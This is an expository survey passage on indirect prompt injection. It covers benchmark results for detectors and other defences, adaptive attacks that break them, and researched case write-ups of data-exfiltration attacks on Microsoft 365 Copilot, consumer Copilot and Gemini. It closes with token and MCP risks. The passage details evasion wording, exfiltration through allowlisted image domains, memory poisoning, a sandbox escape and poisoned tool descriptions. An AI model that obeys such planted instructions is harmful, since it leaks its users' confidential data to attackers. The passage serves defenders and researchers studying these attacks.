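A detector is a separate model, usually a small one, that reads incoming text and classifies it as safe or suspicious. Detectors are popular because a company can add one to any assistant without retraining the assistant. Their drawback is false alarms. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark with and without a detector. The detector cut successful attacks from 58% to 8%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed without an attack from 83%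 to 41%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues got better results from a "sanitizer", a language model that rewrites each tool's output to remove suspicious instructions. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against it, and GPT-4o still completed 74% of the tasks when there was no attack. But they concluded that the benchmarks were too easy, with faulty scoring, bugs and above all weak attacks, and proposed stronger ones.

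### Attackers who adapt

The US government had already shown how much the choice of attack matters. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had scored among the most resistant on AgentDojo, and it withstood the known attacks much better than its predecessor.

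CAISI's staff and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random part of the Workspace tasks and tested them on the rest, so that the attacks could not be tailored to the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack on the same model, so testing only existing attacks would have made the model seem fairly safe. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they had not been designed for.

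*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) extended this to twelve published defences, some against planted instructions and some against jailbreaks. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. In most of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to write the next batch. In one version a language model rewrote the most promising texts, and in another the researchers trained the attacking model on its own successes. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

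Most of the twelve defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The figures below come from Nasr and colleagues, except for two in the middle column: the StruQ figure is as reported by Pandya and colleagues, and the MELON figure is as reported by Bhagwatkar and colleagues.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
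|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| StruQ | close to 0% (hand-written attacks) | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| MELON | about 1% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's goal as a step the user's task required, such as validation before a message could be sent. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the model treats the attacker's step as part of that request. The attacks on StruQ and Meta-SecAlign often imitated the developer's instructions. StruQ's front end removes reserved tokens from the data, but the attacker did not need them, because ordinary text that sounded like a developer's message had the same effect.

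MELON runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarize in the second run. If both runs call the same tool, the call probably came from the data rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can add a sentence telling the model to ignore the planted instruction if it is summarizing a file.

Detectors did little better against the automated attack, which got past three of the four tested, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. One successful text described a fake company policy that required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. This looks like an attack only to a reader who knows the policy is fake, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block much ordinary office mail. Microsoft's filter also failed to stop EchoLeak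 and a later attack, ReLeak.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and, when testing detectors, the detector's confidence score after each try. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much time or money a criminal would need to break it. They also warn that the percentages for different defences are not comparable because the tests differ. But the contestants, who had less information than the programs, succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a subset that both tried.

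A fixed test overstates safety for two reasons. Developers can train a model on the published attacks or close variants, and it can then score well without having learned to resist attacks in general. More fundamentally, the test averages over attacks written earlier, usually for other models, whereas a real attacker uses the best attack they can find for this one. If a defence stops 99 of 100 known phrasings, the measured attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who discovers the remaining phrasing may succeed nearly every time.

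### What a 1% success rate means

Even a reliably measured success rate describes only one attempt, and an attacker can easily send another email. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 100, this is about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
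| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk over 100 attempts down to 1%, a developer would need a success rate of about one in 10,000 per attempt.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. An attack might always work on one assistant in a hundred and never on the rest. Its average success rate would still be 1%, but an attacker who sent the same email to a single victim 100 times would also have only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can do better than the 63% the formula gives.

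CAISI staff tested attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the chance of all 25 failing would have been less than one in a billion. The average reached only 80% because some attacks almost always worked eventually and others hardly ever did.

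CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a larger contest, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but this is weak evidence because each faced some 19,000 attempts, and even a very robust model might fail once in that many. The differences between models are more informative. Some were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Attacks that succeeded against the most robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was seldom true. Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, keeps part of the attack data secret and plans new rounds every quarter, so that developers cannot simply train their models on known attacks.

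### False facts instead of orders

All of these defences look for instructions, but an attacker can also succeed by lying. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that settles disputes between buyers and sellers. The user tells it to base refunds on the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer could submit evidence that orders the assistant to pay $1,074.99, or evidence that states this is the authorised total. Such a statement contains no instruction, and it concerns the matter that the assistant is supposed to examine.

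The assistant overpays in both versions. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, count both as indirect prompt injection because a source influences a decision it has no authority to make. This is broader than the usual definition, and some readers may prefer to call the second version fraud.

They wrote 90 such cases, varying how the planted text justified the same harmful result. Across five models, 17.0% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. Spotlighting lowered the average only to 15.6%. A defence that detects and removes planted text cut the success rate of direct orders from 15.0% to 2.4%, but that of false statements about the current situation only from 18.6% to 12.1%. The attacks were not tuned to each defence, so these figures probably overstate how well the defences work, as other fixed tests do.

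Training a model to separate instructions from data cannot solve this problem, because a false refund total is data, not an instruction. The assistant needs information about which source to rely on for each question. In this experiment the user provided that information, which seldom happens in ordinary use.

### What people have planted on the web

The people who plant instructions on real web pages may lack the persistence and knowledge of laboratory attackers. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth researcher searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 typical phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. They checked the matches to weed out tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

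Planted instructions appeared on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about eight in a million. The pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Two further sources, which scan the internet for servers, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. Around 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the instructions.

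How much of this is malicious depends on the meaning of the word. The researchers sorted the instructions by purpose, and some have more than one:

| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the reader, mostly by demanding random or useless output | 8,894 |
| Restricting the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Exposing automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI to include a certain word | 3,096 |
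| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website, paper or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruptive instructions as offensive, but site operators placed 78% of all instructions, and the most common targets were programs that copy websites. An operator who tells such a program to return random numbers is probably trying to protect the site's pages rather than get into anyone's mailbox. Instructions meant to promote something are more clearly deceptive. Attempts to steal data made up less than 0.1% of the total, and nine of those 13 attempts targeted only the developer's standing instructions.

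Few of the instructions would have worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models given plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, which showed that a sentence came from a comment or a hidden field, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

The study searched a web archive, which does not include emails, calendar invitations or shared documents. It therefore cannot show that planted instructions are rare in those places, where they would do most harm. Because the search relied on well-known phrases, it found crude attacks, which current models resist best, and would have missed a false company policy or refund total.

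### Manageable or not

The evidence so far supports two views of how much to rely on trained models and filters. One is that planted instructions are like spam, which filters made tolerable without eliminating. Wallace and colleagues thought that far more training data would dramatically improve their results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more resistant to known attacks between versions, and the contest showed that some developers' models resist attacks much better than others. For a user whose assistant mostly reads ordinary web pages, lower success rates mean fewer successful attacks, even if a determined team with unlimited tries could still succeed. Although Nasr and colleagues succeeded in breaking detectors, they still consider them useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

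David C took the other view in December 2025, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He argued that training and filters only make planted instructions less likely to succeed, and that engineers should plan for a model that can still be confused. Not everyone at the AI laboratories disagrees with him. Several of the people who broke the twelve defences work for companies that sell assistants, and Wallace and colleagues left open whether models could ever become robust enough for high-stakes work.

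Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a single successful attack can do. A spam filter that misses one message in a hundred wastes a few seconds of someone's time, but the same miss rate in an assistant that can send mail and open files may let an attacker steal a company's price list, and the attacker can choose when to try again. One attack that often succeeded in CAISI's test got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which would have given the attacker a foothold on the user's computer. Even if the model improves greatly, an assistant with that kind of access poses a risk that can be contained only by limits outside the model, such as narrower permissions or a system like CaMeL, which tracks where data came from.

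## Data leaks through assistants in office suites, 2025–2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, calendar, Teams chats, and OneDrive and SharePoint files through a single interface, Microsoft Graph. It has this access from the day a company switches it on, before anyone adds a connector. Outsiders can put text into several of these places, where the company also keeps its secrets, so an attacker can plant instructions that direct the assistant to confidential data. The services that Microsoft runs around the assistant also provided ways to send that data out of the company.

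Microsoft uses the name Copilot for two products. The consumer Copilot is a chatbot for individuals, who can link it to accounts such as Gmail. Microsoft 365 Copilot works with a company's data inside that company's tenant. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security companies published four sets of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ChatMate and ReLeak) and two on the consumer Copilot (Reprompt and CoSnitch). Microsoft has fixed all of them.

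### EchoLeak

Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can send employees email, which Copilot reads when it looks for an answer. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, stole data this way. The victim only had to receive the message and later ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that message.

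The email first had to get past Microsoft's cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA) classifiers, the models meant to detect such attacks. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the email's recipient, and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. Requests to collect information and put it somewhere are common in office email, and Ravia concedes that such an email is inherently hard, though not quite impossible, to recognise as an attack.

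Next, Copilot had to retrieve this email from a full mailbox. Many search tools for language models convert each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects, and then fetch the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A short email has only one list, so it matches few questions. The researchers therefore wrote a very long email, expecting Copilot to split it into chunks. Each chunk was written as the complete guide to an office topic, such as onboarding, leave of absence or common HR questions, and then repeated the same instructions. A question about any of these topics could then bring the attack into the context window.

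They had also considered a subtler method: randomly changing characters to move a text to a different place in the search space while keeping it readable to a language model. In a test with one of OpenAI's models for this kind of search, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than that between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But they did not know which search model Microsoft used, and the plain headings worked well enough. Ravia gives no figure for how often Copilot retrieved the email or followed its instructions.

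The planted instructions were to choose the most sensitive information in the context window and write it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it. He wants a narrower term than "indirect prompt injection" so that defenders have something more definite to look for, namely an outsider's text that refers to data beyond itself. Aim sells a product based on this idea, so his claim that existing safeguards cannot stop such attacks warrants some caution.

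The researchers then tried four ways of getting the address, and the data in it, to their own server:

1. **A link.** Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them. Markdown, the notation that chatbots use to format text, also lets a writer put a label in the sentence and the address further down, like a footnote. Copilot missed this form. The employee still had to click the link.
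2. **An image.** The same footnote style works for images, which a browser loads without a click. Here the page's content security policy blocked the request.
3. **An image at a SharePoint address.** The policy allowed SharePoint, and one of SharePoint's functions fetches material from any address that a visitor supplies. But the employee first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site.
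4. **An image at a Teams address.** A Teams service would fetch an outside address in the same way, without any invitation.

With the Teams address, the attack needed no click. If an employee asked Copilot about parental leave, her browser would try to load a picture from Teams, and Teams would contact the attacker's server at an address that contained the secret. The email also included a request that its "recipient" never refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports that the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

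A content security policy lists the places from which a page may load material, and is a good defence against a page that tries to contact an attacker's server directly. But the browser can check only the address and cannot control what the server there does with the request. The image list that Ravia reproduces for Copilot had 29 different entries, 11 of which were wildcards that allowed every server under a domain. One wildcard covered sharepoint.com, where every customer has an address, including any attacker who opens an account. Google's list for Bard had failed in a similar way in 2023.

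EchoLeak therefore involved two confused deputies, programs tricked into using their privileges for an attacker. Copilot used the employee's access to company data, and the Teams service then used its place on the allowlist.

Aim reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft made the first repairs in April and the full fix, on its own servers, in May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the attack publicly on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. They also recommend putting tags around outside text and telling the model to treat it as having no authority. This is a form of delimiting, which Hines and colleagues had advised against in 2024.

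Accounts of EchoLeak differ in emphasis on how new it was. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks seen before in a dozen products. Ravia had already argued that in earlier cases the user had to point the assistant at the malicious text, or the attacker could reach only limited data. Both limits applied to the Bard attack. EchoLeak could take anything in Copilot's context window, and a question about routine office business could trigger it.

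### Instructions in a link

Dolev Taler, a researcher at the security company Varonis, found an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that needed no email in the victim's mailbox. The attack, described in *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026), began when the victim clicked a link. Copilot's web address could include the text of a question, so a link could open Copilot with a query already filled in. An attacker could write that query and send the link to someone else. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so the victim had little reason to suspect it.

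This entry point bypasses much of the protection that comes from training models to rank their instructions. Text from a link arrives where the user's request normally appears, so even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would give that text the user's authority.

According to The Hacker News, a security news site, Copilot's safeguards against leaking data applied only to the first request, and Taler bypassed them by having Copilot perform each action twice. His opening instruction also made Copilot fetch further instructions from his server and follow them. These could make Copilot report which files the user had opened that day, where the user lived or what holidays the user had planned, and the server could base each question on the previous answer. Inspecting the link would have revealed very little about what the attacker was taking. The exchange continued even after the user closed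 the chat.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this sort of remote control on a home-made assistant in 2023, and Reprompt worked on a product in everyday use. Varonis reported the attack in August 2025 and Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

In June 2026 Varonis published SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which used the same kind of link against Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search, the part that looks up a company's emails, meetings and files. The attack combined the link with two older kinds of flaw. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, gives the sequence:

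1. An employee clicks a link to Copilot's search page. The text in the link tells Copilot to find an email and write its subject line into the address of an image.
2. Copilot sends its answer to the browser piece by piece as the model produces it. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any HTML code in the answer into harmless text, but it ran only after the answer was complete.
3. The browser displays each piece as it arrives, so it requests the image before the safeguard runs. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first.
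4. The image address belongs to Bing, which the content security policy allows. Bing's search-by-image feature takes the address of a picture and fetches it, and in this case the picture's address is on the attacker's server and contains the subject line.

The attack required all three weaknesses. Without the text in the link, the attacker could not have put HTML into the answer. A safeguard that ran in time would have disabled the image, and without Bing, the browser would have blocked the connection to the attacker.

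Email subject lines often contain login codes that stay valid for several minutes. Varonis also lists meeting notes, salary data and acquisition plans among the material at risk. This claim is plausible because Copilot could search all of these, but the attack steps Taler describes extract only a subject line.

Ravia had published Copilot's list of permitted image domains, which included Bing, a year earlier in his account of EchoLeak. Taler advises companies to treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for data leaks.

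CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), which Varonis published in August 2026, was another flaw in the consumer version of Copilot. As United Nations University explains, a link to Copilot normally only filled in the question, and the user had to press Enter to submit it. A hidden setting in the address skipped this step, so the instruction ran as soon as the page loaded, and closing the tab did not stop it. The instruction had the same permissions as anything the user typed, so a flaw in Microsoft's assistant could expose data in linked Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar accounts. The researchers had Copilot extract whole emails, some with passwords that people had forwarded to themselves or colleagues.

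The more unusual part of CoSnitch involved Copilot's memory, the notes it carries from one conversation to the next. If a user asked Copilot to summarise an attacker's web page, the page could insert instructions into those notes. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the instructions remained after the user changed their password, ended all sessions and re-enrolled their device. These usual remedies for a hijacked account lock out an intruder, but this attacker didn't need continued access because Copilot would read the inserted instructions as part of the user's own stored data.

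Varonis found the flaws largely by prompting Copilot. Its refusals included explanations, which the researchers used to work out how its safeguards operated. They reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August 2026.

### A document that opened the sandbox

Copilot can write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep faulty or malicious programs away from everything else. ChatMate (CVE-2026-32193) used a planted instruction to break out of the sandbox.

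Ori Lahav of Rubrik, a data security company, demonstrated the ChatMate attack in Tokyo in November 2026, as reported in Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. The victim uploads an ordinary-looking document to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in the document make Copilot run code that exploits a path traversal flaw in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. A path traversal flaw lets a program reach files outside the folder it is supposed to stay in. The code escapes the sandbox and opens a two-way channel between Copilot and the attacker.

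From then on, the attacker could send Copilot requests from his own computer and receive its answers. In the demonstration, Lahav asked for a transcript of every document that contained passwords and for summaries of personal meetings. The victim saw only a harmless reply about the document she had uploaded. Unlike an EchoLeak attacker, who had to decide in advance what his email should ask for, Lahav could refine his requests after reading Copilot's answers.

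The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine running it did, so a program that escaped the sandbox could get online. Lahav said that containing AI-written code follows the same principles as older kinds of containment, and that this system had exposed more than its job required. Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April and paid a $48,000 reward. An attacker would need a planted instruction to reach the flaw, which was a path traversal. Engineers can remove this kind of flaw because it is a specific mistake in code, unlike a model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

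### ReLeak

By the end of 2026, Aim's team had become part of Cato Networks, a larger security company. On 3 December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that the victim did not need to open. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot did not carry out direct orders but could be tricked by instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Microsoft's detectors again missed the attacks.

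The attacks differed in how the data got out. Infosecurity Magazine describes three exits:

- **Bing** (CVE-2026-124115). Copilot wrote confidential data into an image address, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server.
- **Background file processing** (CVE-2026-124132). Copilot created a file that contained a web address with the stolen data in it. When Microsoft's servers processed the new file, they fetched the address. The researchers did this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
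- **The code sandbox** (CVE-2026-78501). Copilot ran Python code that got around the sandbox's network restrictions and sent the data straight to an outside server.

The route through background processing is the most instructive of these because it does not involve the victim's browser. Even a perfect content security policy would not have blocked it, because such a policy restricts only what a browser loads. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not anyone opened the file. An employee who noticed something odd and closed the chat would not have stopped the leak.

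The other two routes for getting data out resembled ones that Microsoft had recently dealt with. Antipov compares the Bing route to SearchLeak's, which Microsoft had fixed by mid-June. Cato submitted its reports between 29 July and 20 August, so data could still leave through Bing after that fix. It is unclear whether Microsoft had left Bing's fetching in place or had blocked only one way of using it. Microsoft had also closed the hole behind ChatMate in April, but by summer code running in Copilot's sandbox could again reach the internet by another method, even though Microsoft's documentation stated that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

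Cato's researchers did much of the work with AI agents that, under human direction, wrote test prompts, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues had used similar automated trial and error to break published defences. Cato concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, but the dates of the repairs give its conclusion some support. The researchers did not run the three attacks together, although an attacker with several independent ways to get data out could use another if one failed.

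### Trusted services that fetch outside addresses

In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and two of the three ReLeak attacks, the data left through a Microsoft service that fetched an outside address. This technique is called server-side request forgery: an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request that the attacker cannot make directly. Taler points out that it is more than a decade old.

Many services fetch web addresses for ordinary purposes. Teams does it to preview links, and Bing must fetch a picture before it can search for it. Before Copilot, a person usually supplied the address, which contained only what they had chosen to send. Copilot can write the contents of a private email into an address and pass it to the same service. Connecting an assistant can therefore let private data leak through a service that may not itself have changed.

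This also explains why the problem returned after each repair. To write a safe list of permitted domains, an engineer would have to know every function on every server the list covers, including functions that other teams add later. A wildcard for bing.com or sharepoint.com covers a great many functions. Each time, Microsoft removed an exit from the U × P × E count but could not tell how many remained.

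A better list of trusted domains would not have stopped the other Microsoft attacks. ChatMate and ReLeak's sandbox attack got past a barrier meant to block all outside traffic, and Reprompt had Copilot itself exchange messages with the attacker's server.

### A calendar event as the exit

An attack on Google's assistant, Gemini, did without outside addresses altogether. Liad Eliyahu of Miggo Security reported it in January 2026, and The Hacker News gives the steps:

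1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description.
2. The victim later asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether she has any meetings on Tuesday.
3. Gemini reads the invitation along with the rest of her calendar and follows the instructions.
4. It summarises her private meetings for a particular day, creates a new calendar event and puts the summary in the description.
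5. It gives her a harmless answer.

Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could then see the new event and read the summary. The attack therefore depends on who can see the victim's calendar. But a content security policy would not block it, because creating events is something people want the assistant to do. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT's Chat With Code plugin also used an ordinary function. Google has since fixed the calendar flaw.

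Calendar invitations are useful to attackers because strangers can send them and assistants read them whenever users ask about their day. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi and colleagues planted text in an invitation that made Gemini operate lights and other devices in a home. GeminiJack affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. An attacker could obtain corporate data by hiding instructions in a shared document, an invitation or an email.

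### Repairs, ratings and victims

The table compares the cases. "Data within reach" means the data the assistant could have read for the attacker, which is often more than the researchers took.

| Attack | Product | Entry | Clicks needed | Data within reach | Exit | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | None | Chat history, retrieved mail and files | Image address at Teams | May 2025 |
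| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | Link | One | Chat session and personal details | Copilot's requests to the attacker's server | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link | One | Mail, calendar, indexed files | Image address at Bing | By mid-June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | Link; web page for the memory change | One; a request for a summary for the memory change | Chats, linked Gmail, Drive and Calendar | Request to an outside server | August 2026 |
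| ChatMate | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Document | None after the victim uploads it | Documents and meetings | Two-way channel from the sandbox | April 2026 |
| ReLeak (Bing) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | None | Mail and files open to the employee | Image address at Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak (files) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | None | The same | Background file processing | 11 November 2026 |
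| ReLeak (sandbox) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | None | The same | Direct connection from the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
| Miggo's calendar attack | Gemini | Invitation | None | Private meetings | New calendar event | By January 2026 |

Fixes to the Microsoft products took from about four weeks, for ReLeak's sandbox flaw, to roughly eight months, for CoSnitch. Because both Copilots run on Microsoft's servers, a fix reaches all customers at once and they have nothing to install, but they can do little until it arrives. Ravia believes that no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented EchoLeak.

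The severity ratings are not always consistent. On the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, EchoLeak received 9.3, CoSnitch and ChatMate 8.8 each, and ReLeak's sandbox flaw 8.6, raised from 7.4. The other two ReLeak flaws had no public scores when Cato published its findings. According to Varonis, Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical", its top rating, but Microsoft's CVSS score for the flaw was only 6.5, which counts as medium. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) cites a score of 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The Next Web disputes this, having found 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the database.

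According to The Next Web, the score of 6.5 reflects that the victim had to click. That makes sense for a single victim, but an attacker who wants one company's data can send the link to many employees and needs only one to click. For a large company, the difference between a one-click and a zero-click attack is therefore smaller than it appears from the scores.

None of the reports on the Microsoft attacks describes a real theft. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers and that it had no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak. Varonis found no sign that anyone had abused CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. Microsoft's statements are stronger evidence because it can search its own server logs, while outside researchers mostly have to rely on what others report. Victims are also unlikely to come forward, because Copilot could conceal the email that caused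 the leak, and when Teams or Bing contacted the attacker, the request came from a Microsoft server rather than the victim's computer.

### Confidential emails without an attacker

In early 2026 Microsoft confirmed that Copilot had summarised emails that companies' data loss prevention rules should have excluded. The failure involved no planted instruction. Companies can attach sensitivity labels such as "confidential" to emails and use these rules to keep labelled messages away from Copilot. Cyberoo, a security company, locates the fault in the Work tab of Copilot Chat, which answers questions from company data.

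A code error let Copilot search messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels, according to Microsoft's advisory CW1226324, cited by VentureBeat. Microsoft has said that it fixed the problem, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*.

These folders belong to the user, so the fault did not by itself show one employee's confidential mail to another. But it removed a protection against attacks like EchoLeak. An attacker who plants an instruction can steal only what reaches the context window, so a rule that keeps the most sensitive messages out limits the damage even when the model follows the instruction. While the fault lasted, Copilot could retrieve labelled drafts that a company might have believed were out of its reach.

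The customer's security staff would have had trouble detecting the failure because, as VentureBeat explains, it took place entirely inside Microsoft's systems. No file appeared on an employee's computer, no unusual traffic left the company's network and no suspicious program started, so the tools that watch for such events had nothing to detect. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the AI security firm Zenity, nevertheless thinks companies should assume that agents will find sensitive data and focus on detecting quickly when they do. For an assistant that runs on its vendor's servers, this works only if the vendor records what the assistant retrieved and lets the customer see those records.

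## Connectors and stolen access tokens, 2025–2026

Microsoft runs both Copilot and the mailboxes that Copilot searches, so it could fix the flaws behind the attacks on Copilot by itself. When ChatGPT reads a Gmail account, OpenAI runs the assistant and Google stores the mail. Google receives a request with a valid token, and OpenAI's software runs a tool that the user connected, so neither company can easily tell whether a stranger's email triggered the request. A thief who steals the token that connects the two services can also read the mail without using the assistant.

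### What a user grants when she connects a mailbox

When a ChatGPT user connects her Gmail account through OAuth and approves the permissions OpenAI requests, Google gives OpenAI's servers two credentials. The access token opens the mailbox but typically expires after about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, often until someone revokes it, and OpenAI's servers can exchange it for a new access token without her approval each time. This lets an assistant summarise her mail before she wakes up, but a connector she tried once and forgot may still have access months later.

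Google's usual permission scope for reading mail covers every message in the mailbox, so an assistant asked to find one hotel booking can also read years of bank notices and password resets.

The company that runs the connector normally keeps the tokens on its own servers. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. No password or second factor is needed, because the user supplied those when she approved the connection. A refresh token usually works only with the connector's own credentials, but an intruder on the company's servers may find both. A small firm with 10,000 users can therefore hold 10,000 valid tokens for other companies' services.

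### What the Model Context Protocol adds

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an assistant with a service. Connecting 20 assistants to 50 services could require 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each assistant and each service needs only one piece of software, or 70 in all, which helps explain why the protocol spread so fast. *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025) reports that Anthropic designed MCP to let the desktop version of its assistant, Claude, reach local files and simple tools. Within a year, hundreds of MCP servers connected assistants to everything from security software to household devices.

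An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI assistant. When the assistant connects, the server's tool descriptions go into the model's context window, so whoever writes the server can add text there before the model has fetched any data. In April 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated the danger with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also included instructions to read a file of private credentials on the user's computer and pass the contents to the tool as an extra input. A server's operator can also change a description after the user has approved it.

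Anyone can write an MCP server for someone else's service. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security examined postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let assistants send email through the Postmark service. The first fifteen versions worked properly, but the next secretly sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to an address controlled by the package's developer. The attack needed no planted instruction because users had installed the code themselves.

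The protocol's rules on authorisation came late. Samuel Colvin, who helps to maintain its Python software, told Olvera that the designers could have planned this part more deliberately, and that many servers were slow to adopt it once it existed. A revision in March 2025 based authorisation on OAuth, and another in June tightened it:

- An assistant must name the server for which it wants a token, and a server must refuse a token meant for a different one. Otherwise a dishonest server could collect tokens from its users and present them elsewhere.
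- A server may not pass the assistant's token on to a further service. It has to obtain a separate token, so that the further service can tell which program is calling.

A November 2025 revision made it easier for a server to start with few scopes and request more when a task needs them. Authorisation was still optional in that version, and a server on the user's computer generally takes its credentials from the computer's settings.

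These rules determine which program may call which server, but not what a model does with the text the server returns. They also only partly establish who was responsible for a call. Jason Keirstead of Simbian, a security company, told Olvera that companies are used to giving a program its own account when it does the same thing every day. An agent, however, uses different systems from one request to the next. He expects tracing an action back to a person to become "a total disaster" in a firm where 100,000 employees all have agents.

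### Documents and tickets from strangers

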